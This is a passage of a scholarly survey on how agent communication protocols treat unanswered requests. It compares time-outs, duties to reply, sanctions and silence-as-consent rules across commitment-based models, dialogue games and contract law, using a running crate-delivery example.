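The request doesn't bind the carrier, but a bare "yes" is now enough to create the commitment. If the carrier has sent nothing by the time-out at noon on Tuesday, the system cancels the precommitment. An acceptance at 12:20 then has no effect, because the accept method works only on an object that is still a precommitment. FIPA's Request protocol has no rule for a deadline that passes without a reply. Under Fornara and Colombetti's model, both programs can work out that there is no deal, whether the carrier crashed, was slow or held out for a better load.

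That certainty depends on the model's assumption that the whole system has a single state, in which other agents can observe each commitment object. If the buyer and the carrier kept separate records, they could still disagree about whether an acceptance sent at 11:59 had arrived in time.

It is also unclear who sets the time-out. Neither the request nor the method that creates a precommitment takes a time-out as an argument, and Fornara and Colombetti describe the time-out for requests only as "predefined". FIPA's reply-by parameter, by contrast, lets the buyer ask for an answer about this particular crate by noon on Tuesday. A designer could easily add a similar argument to the request and the method.

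An agent that says nothing may still do what the other asked, as when someone hears "please close the door" and just closes it. Rule 5 covers such cases by moving the precommitment straight to fulfilled, without any acceptance. But the rule applies only while the precommitment lasts. If a carrier ignores the request and delivers the crate on Friday, three days too late, the record does not count the delivery as fulfilling it. As printed, the rule also covers only requests with no condition attached.

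Another difficulty with Rule 5 is telling whether an act was a response to a particular request. The carrier might have been moving the crate anyway, on someone else's order. Fornara and Colombetti suggest that the agent could refer explicitly to the request when it acts. This would work, but the agent would then not be quite silent.

### A proposal with no answer

The buyer in the running example also offers money, which makes its message a proposal. Fornara and Colombetti define a proposal as two acts that the sender performs together:

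propose(a, b, P, Q) = conditionalRequest(a, b, P, Q) ∧ conditionalPromise(a, b, Q, S)

Let a be the buyer, b the carrier, P "crate delivered by Friday" and Q "100 euros paid by Wednesday". S is the statement that the carrier has taken on a conditional commitment to deliver if paid. The proposal creates two objects:

C₁(precommitment, carrier, buyer, P | Q)

C₂(conditional, buyer, carrier, Q | S)

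The buyer's promise to pay depends on the carrier's commitment to deliver, not on the delivery itself. The carrier will deliver only after payment, so if the buyer promised to pay only after delivery, neither would ever have to act.

Suppose the carrier accepts at ten on Tuesday. C₁ becomes conditional, which makes S true, and rule 3 then activates C₂. Acceptance has now bound both sides, and the buyer has to pay by the end of Wednesday. If it doesn't, it violates C₂, while rule 4 cancels C₁ and frees the carrier's truck.

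If the carrier stays silent, the system cancels C₁ at noon. The time-out does not end C₂, the buyer's promise, because the time-out field matters only for precommitments and C₂ is already a conditional commitment. Unless the carrier cancels C₂, only rule 4 can end it, and rule 4 applies only once S is false. Under the notifier's rules, S becomes false when its period runs out. But the definition of propose gives S a statement and no period, and Fornara and Colombetti's worked example states periods for P and Q but none for S.

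Part of the answer is elsewhere in the model, which requires a condition's period to precede the content's period. Both periods in the worked example start at the same moment, so "precede" can only mean that the condition's period ends earlier. The period for S should therefore end before Wednesday's payment deadline. If the designer ends it at noon on Tuesday, rule 4 cancels the buyer's promise when the time-out cancels the carrier's precommitment, and neither party is bound.

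Without an end date, the buyer's promise stays on the record indefinitely. Nothing can trigger it, because the carrier can no longer accept C₁. The buyer can't remove it either, because only the creditor may cancel a conditional commitment, and the creditor is the carrier, which isn't answering. If the buyer's program set money aside for every open promise, it would keep 100 euros idle for a deal that ended on Tuesday.

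The worked example does not cover a carrier that stays silent. In Fornara and Colombetti's diagram of the exchange, two arrows lead on from the proposal, one for accepting and one for rejecting. Further arrows cover payment and delivery, each of which may or may not happen in time. No arrow covers the time-out, although the diagram allows arrows for events, such as a missed payment, as well as for messages. If the carrier never replies, the exchange stays in the state it reached just after the proposal, which is not a final state.

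Fornara and Colombetti write that the protocol clearly meets their soundness conditions, one of which is that no commitment may still be open in a final state. Every final state in the diagram meets this condition, but only because the protocol never reaches a final state if the carrier stays silent. A small repair would be to give S an end date and add a time-out arrow to the same state as a refusal.

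### Refusal, withdrawal and silence end alike

Suppose the designer has made that repair, so that both objects are cancelled by Tuesday afternoon. C₁ ends in the same state whether the carrier refused, the buyer withdrew its request, or noon passed without an answer, and no field gives the reason. Another buyer therefore couldn't tell from the commitment objects whether this carrier had left forty requests unanswered or promptly refused all forty.

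The worked example makes the record even less clear. The reject method sets a precommitment to cancelled, but the example lists a refused one as empty, which is the state of an unused object. If the example is followed, the record would look as if the buyer had never asked.

A system that also stored the messages could tell some of these outcomes apart, because a refusal leaves a message from the carrier, a withdrawal leaves one from the buyer, and a time-out leaves neither. It still could not distinguish strategic silence from a crash. *Defining Interaction Protocols using a Commitment-based Agent Communication Language* (Fornara and Colombetti, 2003) defines two states of a conversation as equivalent if they differ only in commitments that are fulfilled, violated or cancelled. A request that ended in silence and one that ended in refusal therefore lead to equivalent states.

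A defender of the view can accept all this but deny that it is a fault. The objects record commitments, and the carrier had none on Monday or Tuesday, so it cannot have broken one. Singh's analysis of "conversation for action" supports this defence. In that protocol, by Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores, one agent makes a request and the other may promise, reject or make a counter-offer. If no earlier commitment obliges the second agent to honour the request, he observes, ending the conversation at that stage only announces that it is over and changes nobody's commitments. In that case, omitting the announcement leaves all commitments unchanged too.

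A practical argument also supports this view. If silence counted against an agent, anyone could send a carrier requests and force it to spend effort on refusals to protect its reputation. The buyer does not have to wait for the full period to end, either. As creditor of the precommitment, it may cancel C₁ at any time before the carrier accepts. S can then never come true, so the buyer's own promise has no further effect.

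This defence works for debts, but it does not cover the disadvantage of waiting, which a carrier can impose on the buyer without owing anything. Until noon on Tuesday, the carrier can take the deal with one word or leave it, while the buyer must either keep its offer open or give up the chance of an acceptance. The time-out limits how long this lasts but does not discourage a carrier from using all the time available. Fornara and Colombetti don't discuss that possibility, even though they describe agents in open systems as self-interested.

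### How the authors changed the treatment

Fornara and Colombetti's 2002 paper ends by suggesting that the time-out could be the deadline of a further commitment, to react to what others say. Their later work moved in that direction, but not at once. In the 2003 version, the time-out became an optional part of the notation and gained a numbered rule of its own. A precommitment is now called "unset", and t is the time-out:

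If the current time is later than t: C(unset, a, b, P | Q, t) → C(cancelled, a, b, P | Q)

The treatment of unannounced action also changed. When an agent carries out an unconditional request without having accepted it, the commitment becomes active and then fulfilled, so the act takes the place of acceptance.

The 2003 version also provides a way to release the buyer from an open promise. The notifier may now mark a statement as false before its period ends if it can infer that the statement can no longer come true. Once the system has cancelled the carrier's side, S can never come true, so the notifier may mark it false and the buyer's promise lapses. This works only if the designer has supplied a rule that lets the notifier draw that inference.

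The same paper then applies the model to an English auction, where most participants say nothing most of the time. The auctioneer's call for bids is a request to every client, so each round creates one unset commitment per client. The printed specification gives none of these a time-out. If ten clients receive a call and one bids, nine unset commitments remain. Their content becomes false when the bidding period ends, but no update rule covers an unset commitment whose content is false. They would then still be open when the auction closed, although the paper requires every commitment in a final state to be cancelled, fulfilled or violated. Adding the optional time-out to each call would solve the problem.

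Fornara, Viganò and Colombetti then removed the time-out in stages. *Agent Communication and Institutional Reality* (2004) kept a time-out label in its diagram of a commitment's life, although the commitment no longer had a field to hold the time. The revised model in *A Communicative Act Library in the context of Artificial Institutions* (2004) dropped the label. In the fuller account, *Agent communication and artificial institutions* (2006), an unanswered request stays unset until the debtor or the creditor cancels it. The carrier is still not bound, but by default it now has no deadline for accepting.

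The 2006 model also makes it difficult for a buyer to ask again. An agent can create a commitment only if none exists, in any state, with the same debtor, creditor and content. A second, identical request therefore does not count as a request, and the buyer has to change something in the content, such as the delivery period. This version omits proposals because it cannot represent a commitment that the creditor must accept.

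The 2006 model no longer treats all silence alike. It brings back deadlines as norms, which are rules that create or cancel commitments when some event occurs. For example, when an auction's start time arrives and at least two participants have registered, a norm commits the auctioneer to opening the auction within a set interval, δ. An auctioneer that does nothing during that interval violates a commitment to the system. Once a round opens, bidders have permission to bid but no obligation, so a bidder that stays silent owes nothing, as in 2002.

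*Artificial Institutions* (Fornara, Viganò and colleagues, 2008) describes rules that change the record at a fixed time without any agent acting, such as one that closes a competition at a set hour. A designer could use such a rule to cancel unanswered requests at noon, which would restore the old time-out.

They also define autonomy differently. In their view, an autonomous agent is by definition able to violate norms, and the system should detect violations and respond, for example with sanctions. A carrier that is autonomous in this sense can always keep silent, but a norm may still make its silence a breach. Chopra and Singh use a stricter sense, in which merely requiring an agent to send a message violates its autonomy. Both senses support the conclusion that an unanswered request creates no duty to deliver, but only the stricter one also rules out a duty to reply.

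## The view that a message creates a duty to answer

A request can give the carrier a duty to answer while leaving it free to turn down the delivery. As under Fornara and Colombetti's time-out, a carrier that has sent nothing by noon on Tuesday owes no delivery, but on this view it has broken a rule by staying silent.

### Discourse obligations

An early form of the view comes from research on programs that converse with people. In *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (1994), Traum and Allen tried to explain why a hearer responds to a question at all. In most models of the time, the hearer works out the speaker's goal, adopts it and answers to achieve it. These models don't explain why people tell a stranger the time when they have no interest in the stranger's plans, or why a politician determined to give nothing away at a press conference still says something when asked a question.

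Traum and Allen argue that a question obliges the hearer to respond, whatever the hearer wants. The obligation comes from the social rules an agent lives by, and an action is obligatory when its occurrence follows logically from those rules. A discourse obligation is an obligation to say something, and a hearer who doesn't know the answer can meet it by saying so.

In Traum and Allen's account, an agent that receives a request must accept or reject it and make the decision known. They write in one sentence of the paper that a request creates an obligation to perform the action itself, which in the crate example would commit the carrier to a delivery merely because the buyer had asked. But their table of rules and their program require only a reply.

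The program managed conversations for TRAINS, an assistant for planning rail freight. In the sample dialogue, a user wants a boxcar of oranges in Bath by 8 a.m. The program keeps a stack of unmet obligations for each side, deals with the most recent first, and turns to its own plans only when it has no obligations left. It can also break an obligation that conflicts with its goals. Traum and Allen reject models in which agents cannot violate social rules, and say that others can hold a violator accountable.

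This account is hard to apply to a market. Traum and Allen give each agent its own rules and do not require the two sides to share any. A buyer would have little basis for complaining that a carrier had broken a rule that only the buyer followed.

The timing of the duty is also a problem, because in TRAINS the program becomes obliged to address a request only when it decides to acknowledge it. Acknowledging is only a "weak" obligation, which the program ranks below what it already intends to say. Under this rule, a carrier that read the buyer's request but never acknowledged it would owe no answer. This does little harm in TRAINS, where the program and the user are working on the same plan, but a carrier holding out for a better load could use it to avoid answering.

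### Flores and Kremer's protocol for proposals

Flores and Kremer, in *A Principled Modular Approach to Construct Flexible Conversation Protocols* (2004), base the duty on rules that both sides follow. They wanted a protocol to determine whose turn it is to speak, and obligations do this: the agent that owes a reply is the one expected to send the next message. Their commitments have three places, SC(debtor, creditor, action), with no antecedent. A proposal suggests either creating or removing one of these commitments, and four policies govern what follows:

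1. Sending a proposal obliges the hearer to reply with an acceptance, a rejection or a counterproposal.
2. Sending a reply removes the replying agent's obligation to reply.
3. A proposal followed by a matching acceptance, within the time allowed, creates or removes the commitment, together with the obligations that go with it.
4. Once the agents have created a commitment that they can discharge, one of them, usually the debtor, is responsible for proposing its discharge.

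In the crate example, leaving the payment aside, the buyer's message on Monday proposes SC(carrier, buyer, deliver the crate) and sets noon on Tuesday as the reply deadline. Policy 1 immediately obliges the carrier to reply. The buyer acquires a matching obligation to hear the reply, because Flores and Kremer treat speaking as a joint action with a part for each side. What happens next depends on the carrier:

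| What the carrier does | Its duty to answer | The commitment to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts at ten on Tuesday | Ends | Begins |
| Rejects at ten | Ends | Never begins |
| Makes a counterproposal at ten | Ends, and the buyer now owes a reply | Begins only if the buyer accepts the new terms in time |
| Accepts at 12:20 | Ends | Never begins, because the acceptance is late |
| Sends nothing | Continues | Never begins |

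If the carrier accepts in time and delivers on Friday, policy 4 requires it to propose that the two sides discharge the commitment. The buyer then has a duty to answer, as with any other proposal.

Unlike FIPA's refuse, a rejection here doesn't require the carrier to believe that the delivery is infeasible. A carrier with an empty truck can therefore truthfully turn the buyer down, so it can't claim that silence was its only honest choice.

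The duty also binds the manager, the party that invites bids. In Flores and Kremer's version of the contract net, a bidder's message proposes that its commitment to make an offer is now complete, and the manager has to reply. If the manager agrees to evaluate the bid, policy 3 obliges it to do so and report the result. A bid doesn't commit the bidder to the work, because the manager's award is a further proposal that the bidder may reject. A silent buyer therefore doesn't get the free option on five trucks that FIPA's protocol seems to give it. However, a buyer can choose the cheapest bid and then have the carrier reject the award.

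Flores and Kremer say their model respects autonomy because agents negotiate commitments instead of having them imposed. This is true of the commitment to deliver, but the buyer alone creates the duty to answer by sending a message. Chopra and Singh's stricter notion of autonomy rules that out.

### A commitment made on joining

Fornara and Colombetti suggest a way to base the duty on consent. At the end of their 2002 paper, they propose treating the time-out on a precommitment as the deadline of a second commitment, which they call a conversational commitment. Every agent that decides to take part in an interaction thereby commits to react to what the other participants say. They cite Traum and Allen's work as addressing a similar problem.

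They give no formula, but their notation can express the idea. If the carrier has joined the interaction, the buyer's request would put two objects on the record:

C₁(precommitment, carrier, buyer, crate delivered by Friday)

C₂(active, carrier, buyer, carrier accepts, rejects or performs by Tuesday noon)

If the carrier sends nothing, the time-out cancels C₁ at noon, and C₂ is violated because its content can no longer come true. If the carrier rejects the request at ten, C₁ is also cancelled, but C₂ is fulfilled. Since C₁ is cancelled in both cases, only the status of C₂ shows whether the carrier refused or stayed silent.

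It is hard to say when an agent has decided to take part. If a carrier joins by replying to its first message, a carrier that never replies has never joined, and the commitment does not cover the silence that matters most to the buyer. If it joins by registering with a marketplace, it has agreed in advance to answer every buyer there. The second reading protects the buyer more. It resembles Singh's case of an agent whose role commits it to accepting requests, although here the role requires only a reply.

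Fornara and Colombetti left the idea for further research. They expected it to explain time-outs, and they also hoped to derive their soundness conditions for protocols from general principles about conversational commitments. Their 2003 paper does not pursue this, and it does not cover how to handle violations.

### Expectations with deadlines

A third group of researchers made it possible for a program to detect a missing message. *Logic programming with social features* (2008) describes SOCS (Societies Of ComputeeS) as a project funded by the European Union to model and verify open societies of agents, which the project called computees. In *Modelling Interactions via Commitments and Expectations*, Torroni, Chesani and colleagues (2009) explain SCIFF, the language on which the project's monitoring system, SOCS-SI, runs.

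SCIFF has two main kinds of statement. H(p, T) records that event p happened at time T, and E(p, T) states that p is expected to happen at T. Rules link the two, so that one event can create an expectation of another. A duty to answer the buyer's request could look like this:

H(tell(Buyer, Carrier, request(Job, D), ID), T) → E(tell(Carrier, Buyer, answer(Job, A), ID), T₁) ∧ T < T₁ ∧ T₁ ≤ D

Here D is the reply deadline, ID identifies the conversation, and A is either "agree" or "refuse". When the buyer sends the request on Monday, the monitor adds an expectation that the carrier will answer after T and no later than D. It compares each new event with that expectation. If noon on Tuesday passes without a matching answer, the monitor reports a violation at once, without needing to read the carrier's program or wait for the buyer to complain.

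The deadline is essential. Torroni and colleagues give a similar rule under which a merchant must always respond to a request for a price, but the response need only come after the request. A merchant that has been silent for a month may still respond tomorrow, so the monitor cannot yet call the silence a violation. Singh's claim that a receiver will "eventually" take on a requested commitment has the same problem.

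An expectation has no debtor or creditor, and SCIFF does not assign responsibility for it. The carrier's name appears in the rule as the sender of the missing message, but the violation means only that an expected event did not occur. Torroni and colleagues also assume in their worked example that the network is reliable and messages arrive almost instantly. Without that assumption, proving that the carrier sent no reply is a separate problem.

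They did not apply the duty everywhere, either. Their worked example is NetBill, a protocol for selling cheap digital goods such as journal articles. The customer may withdraw until it sends a payment order, and the merchant until it signs that order and passes it to the payment server. The specification therefore does not require anyone to send the next message while the parties are discussing the price or delivering the encrypted goods. Once the customer has sent the payment order, the merchant must forward it, the server must return a result, and the merchant must send a receipt.

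It is sensible for the duty to begin here, because a customer who has authorised a payment has more to lose from silence than one who has only asked for a price. But a duty that begins here would not help the crate's buyer on Tuesday, because no money has been paid by then.

### Answering without deciding

Under Flores and Kremer's policies, a carrier can satisfy a duty to answer without deciding anything, because a counterproposal counts as a reply. The carrier could offer to deliver for 140 euros, receive a new proposal from the buyer, and then ask for Saturday instead of Friday. Flores and Kremer say that such an exchange could in theory continue "ad infinitum", and that in practice the agents' reasoning, competence or endurance limits it, though endurance is a weak limit on programs because they do not get tired.

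They do define a cap, κ, on consecutive counterproposals. With κ = 1, the protocol automatically rejects any counterproposal, and with κ = 2 it rejects the second in a row. If both sides keep replying on time and each message allows a time d for a reply, the exchange lasts at most κ × d. If each period is one day and the first starts at noon on Monday, a cap of 3 would let the carrier and the buyer reach noon on Thursday without a deal, one day before the crate is due.

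Flores and Kremer introduced the cap to measure flexibility, not to prevent stalling. A single proposal can reach acceptance through 2^κ − 1 sequences of messages. For a whole contract net, which links four proposals, they count 8 successful sequences out of 68 when κ = 1, and 375 out of 1,935 when κ = 2. In FIPA's version they count four sequences, only one of them successful. Each additional route to a deal gives honest agents more room to negotiate but also gives a carrier another way to put off deciding.

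Still, a counterproposal puts the carrier in a weaker position than silence does. It rejects the original proposal, so the buyer learns at once that its terms have failed and can approach another carrier. It also commits the carrier if the buyer agrees to 140 euros in time. A carrier can avoid that commitment by asking for an absurd price, since the policies do not require a counterproposal to be serious. But the buyer learns nearly as much from such a message as from a rejection, so the duty to answer makes stalling visible even though it can't force a decision.

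The carrier can also comply by waiting until 11:59 and then rejecting the request. Until then, it keeps the same choice as a silent carrier. A duty to answer by a deadline therefore does not discourage strategic silence before the deadline. The buyer gets a definite refusal by noon, but no earlier decision.

### Duties imposed by a crowd of senders

If every proposal obliges its receiver to reply, anyone who can send messages can create work for anyone else. In Flores and Kremer's example, an agent's opening request has no preconditions and is available at every stage of the conversation. A thousand buyers, or one buyer with a thousand identities, could send the carrier a thousand delivery requests and oblige it to answer them all.

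The sender also chooses the deadline. Flores and Kremer's formal definition of the opening request requires only that the reply deadline be no earlier than the time the request is sent. A hostile buyer could set a deadline that expires almost as soon as the message arrives, putting the carrier in breach before its program has read the request.

Part of the answer is that a program can reject a thousand requests far faster than a person could, and one standard rejection would satisfy policy 1 each time. This works for a carrier that can recognise the requests it doesn't want, but less well for one that must first check its trucks and prices, because the sender then makes it do that check as well as send a reply.

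A designer can also restrict who may create the duty. Flores and Kremer mention that the opening request could have a precondition, such as that the agents have not already adopted the same commitment. That would stop a buyer from asking again for a delivery already agreed, but not from repeating an unanswered request. A minimum reply period and a limit on open requests per sender would protect the receiver more. Fornara and Colombetti's conversational commitment restricts the duty more broadly, since an agent owes answers only within interactions it has joined. A carrier could then leave a marketplace whose buyers flooded it with requests.

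Traum and Allen's acknowledgement rule protects the receiver still more, because an unacknowledged request creates no duty. *Layered Message Semantics using Social Commitments* (Flores, Pasquier and Chaib-draa, 2005) takes a middle position, in which an agent has made a proposal to another only if the message is shared between them. A request therefore obliges the carrier if the carrier has plainly received it, but not if the network lost it. This is fairer than letting the carrier decide whether it is obliged, provided that a receipt or other public evidence shows that the message arrived.

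### Sanctions for not answering

A duty to reply does not by itself ensure that the carrier replies. Under Flores and Kremer's policies, the carrier owes a reply but faces no consequence for withholding it. In a footnote, they leave the question of whether agents meet their obligations to research on rational social action, where norms, trust, reputation and sanctions influence an agent's willingness to comply.

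In *Modelling Flexible Social Commitments and Their Enforcement*, Pasquier, Flores and Chaib-draa (2005) observe that earlier systems relied on the assumption that agents respect the commitments they adopt. They instead attach sanctions to commitments to give the debtor a reason to comply. A related work, *An ontology of social control tools* (2006), classifies sanctions and philosophies of punishment, and treats both as necessary parts of any mechanism for encouraging compliance.

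These sanctions apply to commitments that agents have adopted, and the silent carrier has not adopted a commitment to deliver. Its duty to answer is not a commitment in Flores and Kremer's model either, because policy 1 creates an obligation directly from the buyer's proposal. To punish silence, a designer would have to extend the sanctions to such obligations or turn the duty into a commitment. Fornara and Colombetti's conversational commitment would do the latter. The marketplace could, for example, attach a 5-euro charge to C₂, and a carrier that missed the noon deadline would owe the charge but not the delivery.

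The carrier can always avoid a charge of this kind by sending a rejection, so the charge puts no pressure on it to accept work it doesn't want. This answers part of the objection from autonomy. The charge also need not be money. If the marketplace published violated conversational commitments, buyers could see that one carrier had ignored forty requests while another had promptly refused forty, and could stop asking the first.

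A carrier whose program crashed on Monday night faces the same charge. A small sanction may be tolerable, much as a library fines a borrower who was ill, and it gives carriers a reason to keep their programs running. A heavy sanction would punish accidents too harshly and make it more profitable for hostile buyers to send requests with impossible deadlines. How severe the sanction can be therefore depends on how strong the evidence is about why the carrier did not answer.

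### After the deadline

These models differ on whether the carrier still owes an answer after noon. Traum and Allen's obligations have no deadline. If the program drops its intention to respond while an obligation is still current, it puts the obligation back on the stack, where the obligation takes priority again.

Flores and Kremer's proposals have a deadline, but it limits only when an acceptance can create a commitment. None of the four policies removes the duty to reply at noon, and policy 2 allows a reply at any time. At 12:20 the carrier can no longer commit itself by accepting, but it can still fulfil its duty by replying. If it never replies, the duty stays on the record indefinitely.

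The buyer may not be able to remove the duty to answer either. The protocol lets an agent reject its own proposal, which ends that exchange, but policy 2 as worded removes an obligation only from the agent that sends the reply. If the buyer hired another carrier at five past twelve and withdrew its request, the first carrier would still owe an answer. A fifth policy could fix this by removing the duty when the proposal ends and recording whether the carrier had met it.

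With a SCIFF expectation, the duty becomes a violation at noon. An answer at 12:20 does not satisfy T₁ ≤ D, so it cannot undo the violation. The same holds for a conversational commitment, because Fornara and Colombetti's notifier cannot change a statement from false back to true. The record is then clear, but the carrier has no further reason to reply. It has already incurred the sanction, and a late refusal would reduce the buyer's uncertainty but would not benefit the carrier.

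SCIFF can restore that reason because its rules allow alternatives. A designer could write that the carrier is expected either to answer by noon, or to answer by six o'clock and pay 5 euros. A carrier that missed the noon deadline could then still comply until six o'clock, and the monitor would report a violation only if the carrier met neither alternative.

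## The view that silence can count as consent

A carrier that breaks a duty to answer may have to pay a 5-euro charge, but its truck is still free on Friday, so it can come out ahead if a better-paid load turns up. A protocol can remove this advantage by treating silence as a yes. A carrier that hasn't answered by noon on Tuesday would then have agreed to the delivery. It might still fail to deliver, but the record would then contain a broken promise to carry the crate rather than only an ignored message.

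The carrier could still wait until 11:59 and refuse, as it could under a duty to answer. To prevent the waiting as well, a protocol would have to make the request binding on arrival. Counting silence as consent and making requests binding on arrival both seem to break the principle that no agent can commit another, so anyone who defends either rule has to explain where the carrier's consent comes from.

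### Singh's two accounts of a request

Singh's social semantics contains one account in which a request binds its receiver and another in which it doesn't. He gives each message type three meanings, which concern whether the message is true, whether the sender is sincere, and whether the sender is justified in sending it. In his table, the first of these, the "objective" meaning of a request from x to y for p, is:

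C(y, x, RFp)

RFp means "p will eventually hold on the course events actually take". The debtor is y, the receiver. Read literally, the formula means that the buyer's message on Monday commits the carrier to delivering the crate eventually, whatever the carrier replies. A second entry in the table also commits the carrier to intending to deliver it.

However, Singh writes in the text beside the table that the sender only "expects" the receiver to commit, and that this expectation is not part of the objective meaning. A programmer following the table would therefore record a debt on Monday that a programmer following the text would not.

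The third, "practical" meaning also has two versions. In the table, it is the requester's claim to the group that the receiver will eventually commit, whereas in the text the claim is that the receiver "has committed to accepting a request from him". Under the second version, a buyer that sends a request is claiming that the receiver has already agreed to accept it.

The table and the text are consistent if they cover different social contexts. Singh calls explicit acceptance superfluous where the context already binds the receiver, so the table could describe requests in such a context and the text could describe requests between strangers. Singh doesn't draw this distinction himself, and he expected some details of the semantics to change.

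The context, the group G in Singh's notation, supplies the missing consent through metacommitments, which are commitments about other commitments. Singh applies them to Winograd and Flores's conversation for action. If agent B has a metacommitment to honour A's requests, the request and B's promise no longer need separate steps, and B no longer has a stage at which to make a counter-offer. A carrier in B's position would therefore lose the chance to refuse or to ask for 140 euros. Metacommitments can also bind the party that invites offers. If A is committed to honouring B's bid, the bid itself creates A's commitment.

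### Writing silence into an agreement

So far the carrier in the example has signed no framework contract. Suppose now that it has, and that under the contract this buyer's requests stand unless the carrier refuses them by noon the next day. The usual notation can express this without any new operation, because the absence of a refusal is a condition like any other. For this crate, the contract gives:

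C(carrier, buyer, request received on Monday ∧ no refusal by Tuesday noon ∧ 100 euros paid by Wednesday, crate delivered by Friday)

The first part of the antecedent comes true when the request arrives. If the carrier refuses at ten on Tuesday, the second part becomes permanently false and the commitment expires. If the carrier says nothing, the second part becomes true at noon. By Singh's rule for antecedents with several parts, this commitment then remains:

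C(carrier, buyer, 100 euros paid by Wednesday, crate delivered by Friday)

An agree message would have created the same commitment. The principle about debtors still holds, because the carrier made itself the debtor when it signed. Silence here takes the place of a decision, unlike the omission of FIPA's optional agree message, where the carrier has made a decision but does not announce it.

The word "received" matters because if the contract said "sent", a carrier whose network lost Monday's message could owe a delivery it did not know about.

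### Claims that stand unless someone objects

Some designers let silence count as consent without such a contract, but mainly for claims. An agent that doesn't challenge a claim becomes answerable for it in the rest of the argument, but doesn't take on a task.

The idea that silence can count as consent comes from dialogue games, which are sets of rules for reasonable argument. Each player has a commitment store, a list of the statements it has made or accepted. Moore and Hobbes (1996), in *Computational Uses of Philosophical Dialogue Theories*, compare the store to a slate that anyone can inspect, and stress that it records commitments, not beliefs.

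The philosopher Charles Hamblin described several such games in his book *Fallacies* (1970). *Burden of Proof in a Modified Hamblin Dialogue System* (Walton, 2011) reports that Hamblin considered a speaker committed to a statement if they make it, agree to it when someone else makes it, or make or agree to other statements from which it clearly follows. In one of these games, which Walton calls the "Why-Because System with Questions", an assertion enters the commitment store of the player who makes it. Hamblin's definition also covers a hearer who agrees, but leaves open whether a hearer can agree by saying nothing.

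In the game DC, which comes from Mackenzie (1979), in *Question-begging in non-cumulative systems*, the hearer can. Its policy is "silence means assent". Yuan, Moore and Grierson (2003), in *Computational Agents as a Test-Bed to Study the Philosophical Dialogue Model "DE"*, set out the rules in a version that Moore had amended:

- **Statement:** stating P adds P to both players' stores.
- **Withdrawal:** saying "no commitment P" removes P from the speaker's store.
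- **Challenge:** asking "why P?" removes P from the challenger's store and adds "why P?" to it. It also adds P to the other player's store.

The hearer is therefore committed immediately and has to act to end the commitment. According to *Formal systems for persuasion dialogue* (Prakken, 2006), these rules are nonstandard, and in most systems a claim commits only the player who makes it.

Suppose the crate arrives cracked, and the two agents argue about who is to blame. Let P be "the crate was cracked at collection" and Q be "the driver dropped the crate".

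| Line | Move | Carrier's store | Buyer's store |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The carrier states P | P | P |
| 2 | The buyer states Q | P, Q | P, Q |
| 3 | The carrier asks "why Q?" | P, why Q? | P, Q |

The buyer is now committed to P, the claim that the crate was cracked at collection, even though it never mentioned P. The carrier objected to Q, so it isn't committed to Q. The buyer can still withdraw P on its next turn, so its consent isn't final.

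A rule like this deals well with evasion in argument, which often means changing the subject. In one of Walton's examples, Alfred accuses Bob of stealing a rake and cites a witness, Mary. Dana replies that Mary has lied in the past. Alfred ignores this and demands proof that Bob did not steal the rake. Under Mackenzie's rule, Alfred would then be committed to the claim that his own witness has lied in the past.

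But the players in these games take turns, so a player that says nothing about P still makes some other move, which shows that its program is running and gives some evidence that it received P. The buyer on Tuesday faces a different kind of silence, because a crashed carrier makes no move at all. DC has no clock, so it has no rule for what happens when a player fails to take its turn.

The rule causes problems even between two players that always reply. Yuan and colleagues built two programs, Simon and Chris, that debated capital punishment by choosing at random among moves that the DC rules suggested. In one exchange, Simon stated that capital punishment is acceptable, Chris stated that it is not, and Simon then demanded that Chris resolve the contradiction in Chris's store. The demand was legal because Simon's statement had entered Chris's store and Chris's denial had not removed it. DC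 also forbids players to restate anything that is in both stores. When Simon asked Chris in another debate whether capital punishment was acceptable, the referee program rejected both "yes" and "no", and Chris could only answer that he was not sure. Across four debates, Yuan and colleagues judged 19 of 258 legal moves fallacious and 24 of the referee's 35 rulings inappropriate, for these and other reasons.

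The revised game, DE, still treats silence as consent but weakens its effect. Each player's store has one list for what the player has asserted and another for what it has conceded by not objecting. A player has to defend its assertions if challenged, but not its concessions. Denying a conceded statement now removes it, and a challenge no longer adds anything to the other player's store.

One fault remained, as a DE debate showed. Simon asserted that capital punishment is acceptable, Chris denied it, and Simon did not object. His silence counted as consent to the opposite of what he had just said, and twenty-two turns later Chris demanded that he resolve the contradiction. Yuan and colleagues suggest allowing such demands only against assertions.

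Singh similarly suggests that if nobody in a group challenges the implicit claims behind a message, those claims could become a consensus to which every member is committed. He offers this as a substitute for mutual belief, which agents cannot reach when messages may be slow or lost. But the consensus is also doubtful under those conditions, because a member that never received the message could not have challenged it.

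These rules don't carry over easily from claims to tasks. A conceded claim can be harmless because the player has no duty to defend it, but a promise to deliver would be worthless to the buyer if it created no duty to deliver. It is also easier to withdraw from a commitment in an argument. The buyer can take back P with one line, while a carrier that finds on Wednesday that its silence has committed it may already have sold the space on its truck.

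### Silence in contract law

Contract law has rules on when silence commits someone to a task or a payment. Under Article 18 of the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, signed in Vienna in 1980, silence or inactivity does not in itself amount to acceptance. The convention wouldn't cover carrying the crate, which is a service, but its starting point is the same as Fornara and Colombetti's.

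The phrase "in itself" means that other facts can still give silence a meaning. Article 18 lets a party accept by an act, such as sending the goods or paying the price, without notifying the other side, if the offer, the parties' established practices or trade usage allow it. Fornara and Colombetti's rule for a debtor that acts without accepting has a similar effect.

Section 69 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an influential summary of American contract law, lists the cases in which a failure to reply counts as acceptance. Three of them are relevant to the crate.

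Someone who takes the benefit of offered services accepts the offer if they had a reasonable chance to reject the services and reason to know that the other side expected payment. This rule is more likely to bind the buyer than the carrier. If the carrier's crew loaded the crate while the buyer's staff watched and said nothing, the buyer might owe the price. The rule could also apply to a software agent that keeps using a paid data feed it could switch off.

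**Silence by invitation.** The buyer might write, "If I hear nothing by noon, I will take it that you agree." Under the *Restatement*, the carrier's silence counts as acceptance only if the carrier intends it to. A carrier holding out for a better load has no such intention, so this exception does not cover strategic silence. The exception also depends on the carrier's intention, which the buyer's program cannot check.

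**Previous dealings.** Silence counts as acceptance where earlier dealings, or something else, make it reasonable to expect a party to speak up if it does not accept. If a carrier has received forty requests from a buyer, answered none of them, and collected the crate every time, the buyer could reasonably treat silence after the forty-first request as acceptance. This exception suits agents best because a program can check it against stored messages and deliveries. But it also gives a carrier a reason to reply explicitly from the start, to prevent such a pattern.

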